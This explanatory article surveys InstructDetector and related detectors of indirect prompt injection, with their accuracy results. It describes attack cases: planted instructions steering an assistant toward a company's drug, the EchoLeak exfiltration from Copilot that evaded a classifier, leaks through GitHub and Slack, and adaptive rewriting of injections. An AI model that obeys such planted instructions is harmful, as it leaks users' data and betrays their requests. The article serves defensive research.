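# InstructDetector: detecting indirect prompt injection from a language model's internal states

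## What is indirect prompt injection, and why look for instructions?

InstructDetector is a defence against indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content a language model will read so that the model follows them instead of its user's request. This external content is any text from outside the conversation, such as a web page, an email, a retrieved document or the output of a software tool. InstructDetector screens it before it reaches the target model, which does the user's task. A separate detector model processes the text, and a small classifier uses that model's internal state to detect whether the text contains an instruction.

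*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstructDetector. Tongyu Wen and seven co-authors released the paper as a preprint in May 2025, and it appeared that November in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

### How a document becomes a command

A language model receives text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. An application built on the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever a search or a tool has returned into one long sequence of tokens. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the vulnerability to this arrangement. An ordinary program can take different inputs through separate channels, but a language model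 has a single context for all of them. It processes that context as one sequence even when developers put markers between the parts, so a sentence in a web page can imitate one from the user.

Training makes this worse because it teaches models to follow instructions. According to Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, models tend to carry out any sentence that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears in the context. They compare the missing safeguard to a rule in some operating systems that a region of memory can be writeable or executable, but never both. In their view, a model malfunctions even when it obeys a harmless request found in a document, because the request came from a source with no authority to make it. Jailbreaking differs in that it depends on the malicious intent of the instruction.

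Wen and colleagues illustrate the attack with a medical example in which an assistant retrieves a document containing an instruction to recommend one company's drug. The user gets what looks like ordinary advice. Companies have since tried something similar. Microsoft (2026) identified more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button sends the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft lists health among the subjects on which the resulting advice could be biased. Unlike in the medical example, the instruction arrives through a link the user clicks, so a screen that inspects only retrieved documents would miss it.

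*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's mail and files, that let an attacker take internal data by sending a single email. Copilot processed the instructions in the email along with the user's other material. The attack then sent the data out through an image that loads automatically, using a Microsoft address that the product's security rules permitted. Nobody had to click anything. The email also got past the classifier that Microsoft had installed to catch prompt injections. The security firm Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it before publication. No one is known to have exploited it.

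Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, cite two similar cases in other products. In one, text planted in a GitHub issue that anyone could read led an agent to expose data from repositories its user had kept private. In the other, a post in a public Slack channel caused Slack's assistant to leak content from private channels.

### What a defence can try to do

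Some defences try to make the target model ignore injected instructions. Spotlighting does this through the prompt, marking external content with delimiters or visible changes to the text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. SecAlign instead trains the model further to prefer responses that ignore the injected instruction. In both cases the injection still reaches the target model, so the defence depends on how well that model resists it.

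Other defences restrict what an agent may do, assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled. CaMeL, for instance, separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, so that text in a tool's output cannot rewrite the plan. Others track where information came from and block sensitive actions that untrusted text has influenced. These limits can be firm, but when Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, those that control execution either raised costs to as much as three times the baseline or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. The problem is worst when the user wants the agent to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file.

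Detectors screen the content before the target model reads it. They leave that model unchanged and can be placed in front of either of the other kinds of defence, but if a detector flags a harmless document, the user loses access to it. InstructDetector is a detector, and its published form discards any text it flags in full. Wang and colleagues classify it as a "model-level" defence because they sort methods by where they intervene and this one reads a model's internal representations, though in use it filters incoming text.

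### Earlier detectors

The simplest detector Wen and colleagues use for comparison is a language model that is given the external content and asked whether it contains an instruction. This requires no training, but the model must be able to give the right answer in words, and the suspect text may influence its reply because it is in the same prompt as the question.

A response check is done after the target model has answered, to see whether the answer still fits the user's task. If a request for a summary produces a casino advertisement, the mismatch is plain. The drug example is harder, because a recommendation of one company's product still answers a medical question. With an agent, the check also has to happen before the agent sends the email or moves the money.

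The remaining comparison, TaskTracker, uses the model's internal states, as does InstructDetector. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, InstructDetector's default model. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its hidden state, with 4,096 entries in this model. Each layer updates a token's hidden state using information from the tokens before it, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text.

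To compute a gradient, researchers choose an output, such as a particular reply, and calculate its loss, a number that is high when the model gives that output a low probability. The gradient shows how much and in which direction a small change to each of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) would change the loss. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on hidden states, gradients or both.

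TaskTracker, a detector by Abdelnabi and colleagues, uses only hidden states, which it collects in two passes. In the first, the model receives only the user's task, inside a template that ends by asking which requests the model is about to execute. TaskTracker records the last token's hidden state at each layer, then repeats this with the external content added. It subtracts the first set of vectors from the second to get an "activation delta". The model's task should be the same in both passes if the external content is only data, but an injected task should shift it, and a probe is trained to recognise that shift from the delta.

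To train and test the probe, they built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting extra tasks into some of the paragraphs. A simple linear probe reached an AUROC above 0.99 on six language models. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.) The test set included jailbreaks and malicious requests, which were both absent from training. A smaller experiment gives more information about what the probe had learned. The probe flagged questions phrased as direct instructions more than the same questions where they occurred naturally in a passage. This suggests that the signal depends on whether the model processes the text as an instruction, and not just on the presence of a question.

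### The premise of InstructDetector

Abdelnabi and colleagues designed TaskTracker to measure how a text affects a known task, partly because they thought defining an instruction was too difficult and error-prone. Wen and colleagues try to detect instructions directly. Their InstructDetector classifies external content without a user task, so an operator can screen a document once, before anyone has asked about it, whereas TaskTracker needs a particular request for its comparison.

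An indirect prompt injection works only if the external content contains an instruction, because otherwise the target model has nothing to follow. An instruction that succeeds must also change the model's internal state, since a model processes a request it is about to comply with differently from a paragraph of facts. If both claims hold, the change should appear in the model's hidden states and gradients, regardless of the instruction's topic or wording.

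Wen and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that an attacker should find it hard to escape detection without weakening the attack, because detection relies on the same property that makes the attack work. Consistent with this premise, detection became much worse when they replaced the detector model with its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions. But this result is not enough to establish the stronger conclusion. The detector model and the target model are usually different, so a text could in principle affect one but not the other, and many harmless documents also contain instructions.

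### Recognising an injection and resisting it

By 2026 the leading models were far better at recognising injections than the models of 2024, but a model that can recognise an attack often does not refuse it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages, each pair being the same page with and without an injection. Most of the injections (32,187) came from live websites that a deployed browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

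Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models two jobs on the attacked pages. In one, the model classified the page as an attack or not. In the other, it worked as an agent on a legitimate task involving the same page, and GPT-5.4 judged whether its answer or actions followed the injection. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model also flagged the page when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, while GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97%.

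This is a good argument for a separate screening step. A model that first classified each page, and stopped when it detected an attack, would have avoided roughly three quarters of the injections that these models followed. The figure pools all fifteen models, so those that often follow injections affect it most. Screening would also have blocked some harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general models at this classification, wrongly flagged between 13.82% and 15.10% of harmless pages, depending on their format. A much smaller detector that Chen and colleagues trained for the purpose reduced this false-positive rate to between 1.35% and 7.40%.

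They did not test InstructDetector, but they did test Llama 3.1 8B, the size and generation of model that InstructDetector reads by default. Judging by its scores, it recognised only about 11% to 16% of the attacked pages when simply asked. A useful detector built on a model this small therefore has to rely on something other than the model's answers, and InstructDetector uses its hidden states and gradients.

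An operator also can't rely on the target model to resist injections. Chen and colleagues also ran the injections against seven agents on 1,024 tasks, this time counting an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's specific goal. The injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks in their original wording. A program then rewrote each failed injection based on the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. This raised the success rates to between 30.66% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 95.41% (Kimi K2).

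Companies that deploy agents already screen content in layers. Kale and Vishwanath describe a fast filter that inspects every tool output and passes whatever it flags to a slower second check, often another language model. Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs across many of its products. A probe on the agent's own hidden states adds little computation, because the agent computes those states anyway. InstructDetector adds more, because it needs a separate pass through the detector model and a backward pass to obtain the gradients. Wen and colleagues consider it better suited to filtering documents in batches ahead of time than to settings where computing power is scarce.

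## How does InstructDetector decide whether a text contains an instruction?

InstructDetector uses a hidden state and the gradient for a one-word reply, "Sure", both taken from layer 14 of the detector model's 32 layers. A small neural network combines the two and labels the document as containing an instruction or not.

### From document to verdict

Suppose the medical article from the earlier example contains an instruction to recommend one company's drug. The detector model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives the article without any user request. InstructDetector first records the last token's hidden state at layer 14, a vector h of 4,096 numbers. Wen and colleagues chose the last token because earlier research had found that its hidden state was the most informative about the whole input.

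For the second measurement they pair the article with the reply "Sure", as if the model had answered the article that way, and compute the loss:

L(d) = −log p("Sure" | d)

Here d is the document and p("Sure" | d) is the probability the model assigns to the reply "Sure" given that document. The loss is about 0.7 when this probability is 0.5 and about 6.9 when it is 0.001. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, then computes the gradient of the loss. A developer training the model would use this gradient to adjust its weights, but InstructDetector leaves the weights unchanged and uses the gradient as a description of the text.

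InstructDetector keeps the gradient only for the self-attention weights of layer 14. Self-attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward part of a layer processes each token separately. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research that links attention to a model's behaviour and feed-forward layers to its stored knowledge, but they report no comparison of the two for this task.

Self-attention in one layer of this model consists of four matrices. Two have 4,096 × 4,096 entries and two have 4,096 × 1,024, which makes about 42 million weights, and the gradient has one number for each. Max-pooling reduces this by dividing the numbers into blocks and keeping the largest in each block. The result is a vector g of 400,000 numbers, or about one for every 105 weights. A linear transformation P then projects g down to 4,096 numbers, the same size as the hidden state. Normalisation puts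 the two vectors on a similar scale, and the method joins them end to end:

z = [norm(h), norm(Pg)]

The combined vector z has 8,192 numbers. It goes into a classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024, 256, 64 and 16 units. The classifier predicts whether the text contains an instruction.

Wen and colleagues trained this classifier on 200 texts, half of them with an inserted instruction. That is very few for a classifier with about 8.7 million weights, and the projection could add far more weights. Wen and colleagues describe the projection only as a linear transformation. If P is a dense matrix with learned entries, it has 400,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 1.6 billion, a fifth as many as the detector model itself. A fixed random projection would be the same size but would need no training.

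With so many numbers per text, even a simple linear rule can almost always separate 200 examples perfectly, so success on the training set means little. But the classifier also did well on texts it had not seen, and its accuracy stayed above 95% even when Wen and colleagues cut the training set to 50 texts. The two kinds of text must therefore differ strongly and consistently in these features, at least when they are built in this way.

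### Why an instruction should change the gradient

Assistants often begin with "Sure" when they agree to a request. The model should give "Sure" a low probability after an article that only states facts, where it would be an odd reply, and a higher probability after an article that contains a request.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output score for "Sure" is p("Sure" | d) − 1, which is close to −1 when the reply is very unlikely and close to 0 when it is almost certain. Backpropagation carries this derivative back through the layers, so a more likely reply tends to produce a smaller gradient.

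The gradient also depends on which parts of the text influenced the prediction. For a weight matrix W, it is a sum over the tokens:

∂L/∂W = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ

In this formula, xₜ is the vector that enters the matrix at token t, and δₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. If the probability of "Sure" depends heavily on the sentence about the drug, δₜ should be large at the tokens of that sentence. Two documents with the same loss can therefore have different gradients. The gradient could also provide information that the hidden state doesn't, because the hidden state describes how the model processes the text but not how that processing affects a particular reply.

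### What each part contributes

Wen and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time. The table gives the accuracy of each version on two tests of 2,000 texts. The in-domain test uses the same kinds of article and instruction as the training set, and the hardest out-of-domain test uses different kinds of both.

| Version | In-domain | Hardest out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, with the reply "Sure" | 99.60% | 96.90% |
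| Hidden state only | 99.30% | 96.20% |
| Gradient only | 99.00% | 96.25% |
| Reply "Yes" | 99.55% | 96.80% |
| Reply "Hello" | 99.45% | 95.90% |
| Reply "I'm sorry" | 99.45% | 95.15% |
| Base version of the detector model | 73.95% | 68.55% |

The hidden state and the gradient each work well alone, and combining them helps a little. On the hardest test, adding the gradient to the hidden state reduced errors by 14 across 2,000 texts. Chance could account for some of that gain, and Wen and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would show how much the results vary. Still, the combination outperformed either measurement alone on all four tests. Its largest gain was on news articles with instructions of the familiar kind, where errors fell from 61 to 33.

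The choice of reply matters more than the small differences in the table suggest. All four versions with different replies also use the hidden state, which alone reaches 96.20% on the hardest test. Adding the gradient lowered the score below that when the reply was "Hello" or "I'm sorry". It helped only with "Sure" and "Yes", the two replies that express agreement. This fits the idea that the useful part of the gradient comes from the model's readiness to comply, although four replies are a small sample.

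Wen and colleagues chose the layer with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which was layer 14 for both hidden states and gradients. Accuracy rose with depth to a peak in the middle layers, then fluctuated and mostly declined. The last layers probably suit this task less because they specialise in predicting the next token.

Replacing the model with its base version, which lacks instruction training, had by far the largest effect, lowering accuracy on the hardest test by 28 points. Instruction training mattered more than size, since an instruction-tuned Llama model with only 1 billion parameters reached 92.55%. The drop in accuracy with the base model is the best evidence that the detector picks up a model's response to instructions. A detector that relied on odd vocabulary or a change of topic should have worked almost as well with the base model, which also represents words and topics.

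A more modest explanation is that instruction tuning teaches a model to carry the request forward to the end of the input, because its reply starts there. A base model may represent the instruction equally well where it occurs but carry less of it forward to the last token. The comparison would then show where instruction-tuned models keep the information, and would be weaker evidence about whether they were about to comply.

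### Is the gradient worth its cost?

A detector that uses only the layer-14 hidden state can stop the forward pass there. Using the gradient requires a forward pass through all 32 layers, because the last layer produces the probability of "Sure". It then requires a backward pass through 18 layers to layer 14. If a layer takes about the same amount of computation in each direction, that is 50 layer computations instead of 14, or about 3.5 times as many. The backward pass also needs more memory, since the system has to store intermediate results from the forward pass.

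Wen and colleagues give no timings, but *Grad Detect* (2026), which uses gradients to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model produces), gives some idea of how much time computing gradients adds. On a model with 3 billion parameters, an ordinary forward pass took 45 milliseconds and a full backward pass added 38. Using gradients from only the last five layers cut the total time from 92 milliseconds to 68. InstructDetector would save less time this way because the layer it uses is in the middle of the model.

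The gradient seems a poor use of limited computation. Wen and colleagues gained 0.70 points on the hardest test by adding it to the hidden state. Keeping both features and switching the detector model to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gained another 1.25 points, and larger models generally did better in their tests. An operator with more computation available might therefore do better to use it for a larger detector model, though nobody has published a comparison of the two options using equal computation.

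### PIShield and a single forward pass

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, tested a simpler design based on nearly the same premise. Their detector also gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the external content without the user's task, and it also reads the last token's hidden state. It uses no gradient, and its classifier is a logistic regression:

p(instruction | d) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets only the 4,096 weights in w and the constant b, and the detector flags a text when the probability exceeds 0.5. Zou and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both selected the layer by validation accuracy, and both chose layer 14. Zou and colleagues選selected layer 34 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is a similar relative depth, but layer 27 of 36 in the smaller Qwen3-4B. The best layer differs between models, so an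 operator who changes the detector model has to search for it again.

PIShield has far fewer weights to train than InstructDetector and used far more data (20,000 examples). Half were clean texts from Wikipedia and a set of instruction-following exercises. In the other half, some texts had an instruction at the end, some had one at a random position in an article, and some consisted of an instruction alone.

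PIShield wrongly flagged an average of 0.5% of clean texts across six sets. Across eight sets of attacks that were not designed to evade it, it missed an average of 1.4%, and at most 6%, on attacks from the TaskTracker dataset. It took 0.033 seconds per text, compared with 0.519 for TaskTracker and about 0.75 to 1.04 for two detectors that use a language model's written answer. Small text classifiers took 0.012 to 0.014 seconds, but most of them missed more than half of the attacks.

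Zou and colleagues did not include InstructDetector in their comparison, and the two papers use different test texts, so we can't tell from their error rates which method is more accurate. PIShield does show that a linear rule on one hidden state can separate these texts well. It also strengthens the evidence about instruction tuning. Zou and colleagues tried every layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but no layer gave low rates of both false alarms and missed attacks. They used 20,000 training examples, so the base model's failure in the earlier experiment was probably not just a result of training on 200.

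### Probes in deployed products

The probes that companies say they use are more like PIShield than InstructDetector. Zenity Labs, the research group of an AI agent security company, describes a system that passes prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applies logistic regression to the model's internal activations. A score above the threshold can trigger an alert or block the conversation, depending on the customer's settings. The system is meant to detect malicious input, including attempts to manipulate the agent and harmful requests of any kind, rather than instructions in general.

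Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found that linear probes on a model's intermediate activations detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. The probes also worked well as a first filter before a classifier that needs more computation. Kale and Vishwanath say this arrangement can cut costs by more than a factor of ten, citing work on deployed probes for risks other than prompt injection. They say the slower check takes about one second per item.

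PIShield and InstructDetector save less compute than a probe on the target model's own hidden states. They process the external content separately from the user's task, which takes an extra pass even if the operator uses the same model for detection and for the task. But they can screen content for a target model whose internal states the operator cannot access. No detector that uses gradients appears in these accounts of deployed probes.

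### What happens to a flagged document

InstructDetector discards the entire document when it flags one, so the assistant in the medical example loses the article's facts along with the sentence about the drug. The user may get a worse answer without knowing that a source is missing. Wen and colleagues propose future work to isolate the instruction and delete only that part.

*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of removing injected instructions, using other detectors. One method splits a flagged document into sentences, classifies each sentence, and rejoins those that appear clean. The other trains a language model to reproduce the injected text, then deletes the longest matching passage from the document. The test documents had instructions for phishing, advertising or propaganda at the beginning, middle or end.

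Sentence-by-sentence removal was more dependable than extraction. With a detector built on Qwen2-1.5B, it removed 94.66% to 98.88% of the injected instructions, depending on their position and the style of attack. Extraction with the same model removed at least 94.66% of instructions at the end of a document, where attacks work best. It removed only 42.33% of instructions in the middle that followed a fake answer, which makes the user's task look finished.

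Removal also made false positives much less harmful. One detector, built on the small language model DeBERTa, wrongly flagged 12.44% of clean documents from a collection it had not been trained on. Discarding those documents would have left about one question in eight without its source. When Chen, Li and colleagues removed only the suspect sentences, Llama 3's answers were 78.00% accurate, compared with 77.77% with no defence.

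InstructDetector would need further testing before it could be used this way. It was trained on whole articles and may be less accurate on single sentences. DeBERTa, for example, was the better of the two detectors on whole documents but the worse one on single sentences. A sentence-level version would also have to compute a separate gradient for every sentence in each flagged document.

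## How accurate is it, and what do the tests measure?

InstructDetector classified between 96.90% and 99.60% of texts correctly when Wen and colleagues tested it on encyclopedia and news articles, some with an inserted instruction. In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained it and tested it on emails, code, tool outputs and other material that agents handle, and its accuracy was 54.2%. They deliberately chose difficult attacks, which explains part of the gap. Another likely cause is that articles are not representative of the structured text that agents read.

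### Tests on articles

Wen and colleagues took their harmless texts from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. They made each attack by inserting an instruction into an article. Some instructions came from LaMini-instruction, a large set of ordinary tasks for training language models. Others came from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection that covers five kinds of application and 250 attacker goals.

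This gives four combinations of article and instruction sources, each tested on 2,000 texts. The classifier's 200 training texts used Wikipedia and LaMini, so only that combination is in-domain. The table shows accuracy with six instruction-tuned detector models.

| Detector model | Wikipedia + LaMini | News + LaMini | Wikipedia + BIPIA | News + BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (default) | 99.60% | 98.35% | 99.45% | 96.90% |
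| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.50% | 93.15% | 97.10% | 92.55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.45% | 96.30% | 99.25% | 95.70% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.55% | 94.75% | 99.40% | 94.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.85% | 97.65% | 99.30% | 97.35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.85% | 98.45% | 99.70% | 98.15% |

For all six models, a new source of articles caused more errors than a new source of instructions. The default model made 8 errors on the in-domain test, 11 when only the instructions changed, 33 when only the articles changed, and 62 when both changed.

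Unfamiliarity explains only some of the errors on news articles. Wen and colleagues also trained classifiers on each of the other three combinations. The one trained on news articles with LaMini instructions still made 30 errors on texts of the same kind, compared with 33 after training on Wikipedia. For news with BIPIA instructions, matching the training data to the test cut the errors from 62 to 39. News text therefore seems harder to classify in itself, perhaps because reporters quote people who make demands or give advice.

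Accuracy never fell below 96.45% in any pairing of training and test data, so the results don't depend on choosing a particular training set. But every attack in the tests is an article with an instruction inserted. The "out-of-domain" tests change the source of the articles or instructions but not the kind of document, so they don't cover long email threads or database records, for example. The tests also have no separate category for harmless documents that contain instructions of their own.

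A general-purpose language model asked to classify the texts does somewhat worse on this material. Zhang and colleagues tested two such models on 1,000 texts from a benchmark they credit to Wen and colleagues. GPT-4o classified 90.3% of them correctly and GPT-5.1 classified 94.0% correctly. GPT-5.1 flagged no harmless texts but missed 12.0% of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues had prompted it to look for attacks rather than instructions, so it may have passed over some inserted instructions because they looked harmless.

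### Tests against a target model

Wen and colleagues also measured how often BIPIA's attacks worked on two target models. With InstructDetector screening the content, the attack success rate fell from 33.57% to 0.12% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 24.06% to 0.03% on Vicuna-7B. The preprint includes both results, but its abstract gives 0.12% while the published abstract gives 0.03%. The lower figure comes from a different target model, not an improved method.

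The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. With the detector in place, an attack succeeds only if it evades the detector and the target model then follows the injected instruction. Most attempts failed even without a defence, so a better measure of the detector is the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeeded with it in place. That share was about 1 in 280 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 in 800 for Vicuna-7B.

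These are very good results, but both target models date from 2023. Chen and colleagues found in browser-agent tests that current models resist most fixed attacks on their own, so the detector would have fewer successful attacks to prevent.

The attack success rate also does not measure how many harmless documents a detector discards, so a detector could reduce the rate to zero by discarding every document.

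### False alarms when attacks are rare

Accuracy does include false alarms, but it combines them with missed attacks. An operator needs to know the two separately, because harmless documents usually far outnumber attacks. The share of flagged documents that really are attacks is:

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of all documents that contain an attack, t is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate.

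The detector's accuracy of 96.90% means that it misclassified 3.1% of the test texts. Suppose an operator screens a million documents, 1% of which contain attacks, and the detector makes errors at that rate on both attacks and harmless texts. It would catch 9,690 of the 10,000 attacks but also raise 30,690 false alarms, so only 24% of its flags would be correct.

The next table shows how much the results depend on the assumption of equal error rates. Its last two rows show the results if half of the test texts were attacks, as in the training set, and all 62 errors on the hardest test were of one type.

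| Assumed errors | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of attacks and of harmless texts (in-domain accuracy) | 9,960 | 3,960 | 72% |
| 3.1% of attacks and of harmless texts (hardest test) | 9,690 | 30,690 | 24% |
| 6.2% of harmless texts, no missed attacks | 10,000 | 61,380 | 14% |
| 6.2% of attacks, no false alarms | 9,380 | 0 | 100% |

The results against the target models weakly suggest that most of the errors are false alarms. Very few of the attacks that would have worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo or Vicuna-7B got past the detector. If it missed equally few attacks in the accuracy tests, nearly all of the 62 errors would be false alarms, and the operator would be close to the 14% row. The evidence is weak because the results against the target models count only effective attacks. If instructions that a model obeys leave a stronger trace, as the premise of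 InstructDetector implies, the detector could miss more of the less effective ones.

Attacks may also appear in far fewer than 1% of documents. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, and the detector misclassified 3.1% of documents with attacks and 3.1% of those without, only 3% of the documents it flagged would contain attacks.

False alarms matter more for an agent, which may read many tool outputs during one task. If the detector wrongly flags 3.1% of harmless outputs, and these errors are independent, a task with ten harmless outputs has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more attacks. To judge that tradeoff, the operator would need to know what share of attacks InstructDetector catches at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, which overall accuracy does not show.

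### An outside test on agent content

Zhang and colleagues built a set of 450 texts, 255 of them attacks, to test a system that chooses among several detectors for each input. They generated the texts from templates of tool outputs, code, emails, web pages and similar material, then reviewed them by hand. They also ran individual detectors alone, including InstructDetector.

It missed 54.9% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 33.8% of the harmless texts. Its accuracy was 54.2%, slightly below the 56.7% that a detector would get by calling every text an attack. Even among the harmless texts that contained no legitimate instructions, it flagged 18.9%.

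The miss rate depended strongly on the type of attack. InstructDetector missed 15.4% of the attacks that openly told the model to abandon its task, 26.8% of those that tried to extract data and 40.5% of those that misused the agent's tools. It missed 74.0% of the attacks hidden in complex material, such as long HTML pages, quoted email threads and code comments. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included more attacks of this last type, which made up 146 of the 255. If the four types had equal weight, the miss rate would be about 39%, still far higher than in the tests on articles.

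The failures on hidden attacks may occur because InstructDetector reads the hidden state of the last token. In a long document with an instruction buried in the middle, that state may mostly reflect the text after the instruction. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues' version of InstructDetector also differed from the original. They describe it as a probe on hidden states and do not mention gradients. Leaving the gradients out would probably matter little, because they added little accuracy in the original tests. A more serious difference is that Zhang and colleagues trained it on their own set of 10,000 examples, drawn from BIPIA and similar public collections, which consisted mostly of short, simple texts with a narrow range of attacks.

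But other detectors trained on the same data did better. A fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 72.7%, and a logistic regression on general-purpose text embeddings reached 66.4%, so the training data can't be the only reason for InstructDetector's low score. The texts could also be classified accurately, since GPT-4o got 92.4% of them right. They were about as difficult for GPT-4o as the material from Wen and colleagues, on which it scored 90.3%.

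The misses would have had consequences for a weak agent. When Zhang and colleagues gave all 255 attacks to an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B, with simulated tools and no defence, it carried out 252 of them. A stronger agent would presumably resist more. The detection results on these attacks are still the most direct evidence of how InstructDetector performs on agent content, and they are poor.

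### Do benchmark scores carry over to agents?

Like InstructDetector, some other detectors vary sharply in accuracy from one test to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen other detectors on BIPIA and two benchmarks of simulated agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and Slack messages, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline.

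Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without running a language model, which produced outputs known to be harmless. He then planted attacks in the data behind the tools and replayed the same calls. Any output that differed from the clean version counted as injected. For each detector and benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless texts, then measured the share of attacks it caught.

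The ranking of the detectors on BIPIA was unrelated to their ranking on AgentDojo. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.01, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of injections, but it caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Even between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.28. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench.

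Liu attributes these differences mainly to the form of the training texts. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as emails and tables with and without attacks. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard did no better at detecting those 53 inside tool outputs (52.1% caught) than the 9 missing from its training data (55.8%). The best detector on both agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, had been trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training sources he searched.

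Unlike PIGuard's, InstructDetector's standard training set contains no BIPIA instructions, so its BIPIA results show that it learned to handle new instructions. But the accuracy tests still placed those instructions inside articles, and Liu's comparison suggests that changing the surrounding text can matter more than changing the attack.

The same problem affects false alarms. At its default threshold, the widely used detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. PIGuard assigned a near-certain probability of attack to a short message confirming a password change. A low false-positive rate on Wikipedia therefore doesn't show that a detector will raise few false alarms on tool outputs. False-positive rates were fairly well correlated between the two agent benchmarks (Kendall's τ = 0.67), so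 a test on one agent's outputs gives some indication of the rate on another's.

InstructDetector might have an advantage on injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task. Its training set consists largely of these, since LaMini instructions are ordinary tasks that have nothing to do with the article around them. Such injections were the hardest for the detectors in Liu's study, and only PIGuard caught more than 39% of those in BIPIA.

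Liu recommends testing a detector on the tool outputs of the agent it will protect, and preferring one trained on similar text. InstructDetector may be easy to retrain on such text, because it needed few training examples. But Wen and colleagues trained it on articles, and Zhang and colleagues trained it mostly on short, simple texts, so neither result shows how well it would do after training on realistic tool outputs.

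## When does finding an instruction fail to find an attack?

InstructDetector classifies a text by whether it contains an instruction, but an operator needs to know whether the text is an attack. Many harmless texts contain instructions, so the detector can correctly find an instruction and still raise a false alarm. It can also miss an attack if the text has no explicit instruction, or if the instruction steers the target model without leaving a clear trace in the detector model.

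### Harmless instructions

Emails, manuals and tool outputs often contain instructions that are not meant as attacks. Whether an agent should follow one often depends on the user's request. Suppose a colleague's email asks the user to send the quarterly figures to the company's accountant. If the user told the agent to deal with the requests in the inbox, sending the figures is part of the job. If the user only wanted a summary, an agent that sends them is following the colleague's instructions instead of the user's.

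InstructDetector processes the email without the user's request, so the email gets the same score in both cases and no threshold can classify both correctly. In exchange, InstructDetector can screen a document before anyone has asked about it.

When Zhang and colleagues tested InstructDetector on agent content, its false-positive rate was 33.8% overall but 18.9% on texts without legitimate instructions. It must therefore have flagged more than a third of the harmless texts that contained such instructions. False alarms also have other causes. Chen, Li and colleagues found that their detectors rarely flagged clean documents of a familiar kind but did flag unfamiliar ones. In an example from Liu, detectors at their default thresholds flagged a fifth of harmless tool outputs.

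### Three classes instead of two

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts external content into three classes: misaligned instructions, which are meant to override the user's request; aligned instructions, which are consistent with it; and text without any relevant instruction.

In one of their examples, a user asks a shopping agent what promotions are available on fashion items. A tool output that only lists a 20% discount contains no instruction. If it also advises checking product pages for discount codes, it contains an aligned instruction. If it instead asks the agent to reveal what expensive items people nearby have added to their wishlists, the instruction is misaligned.

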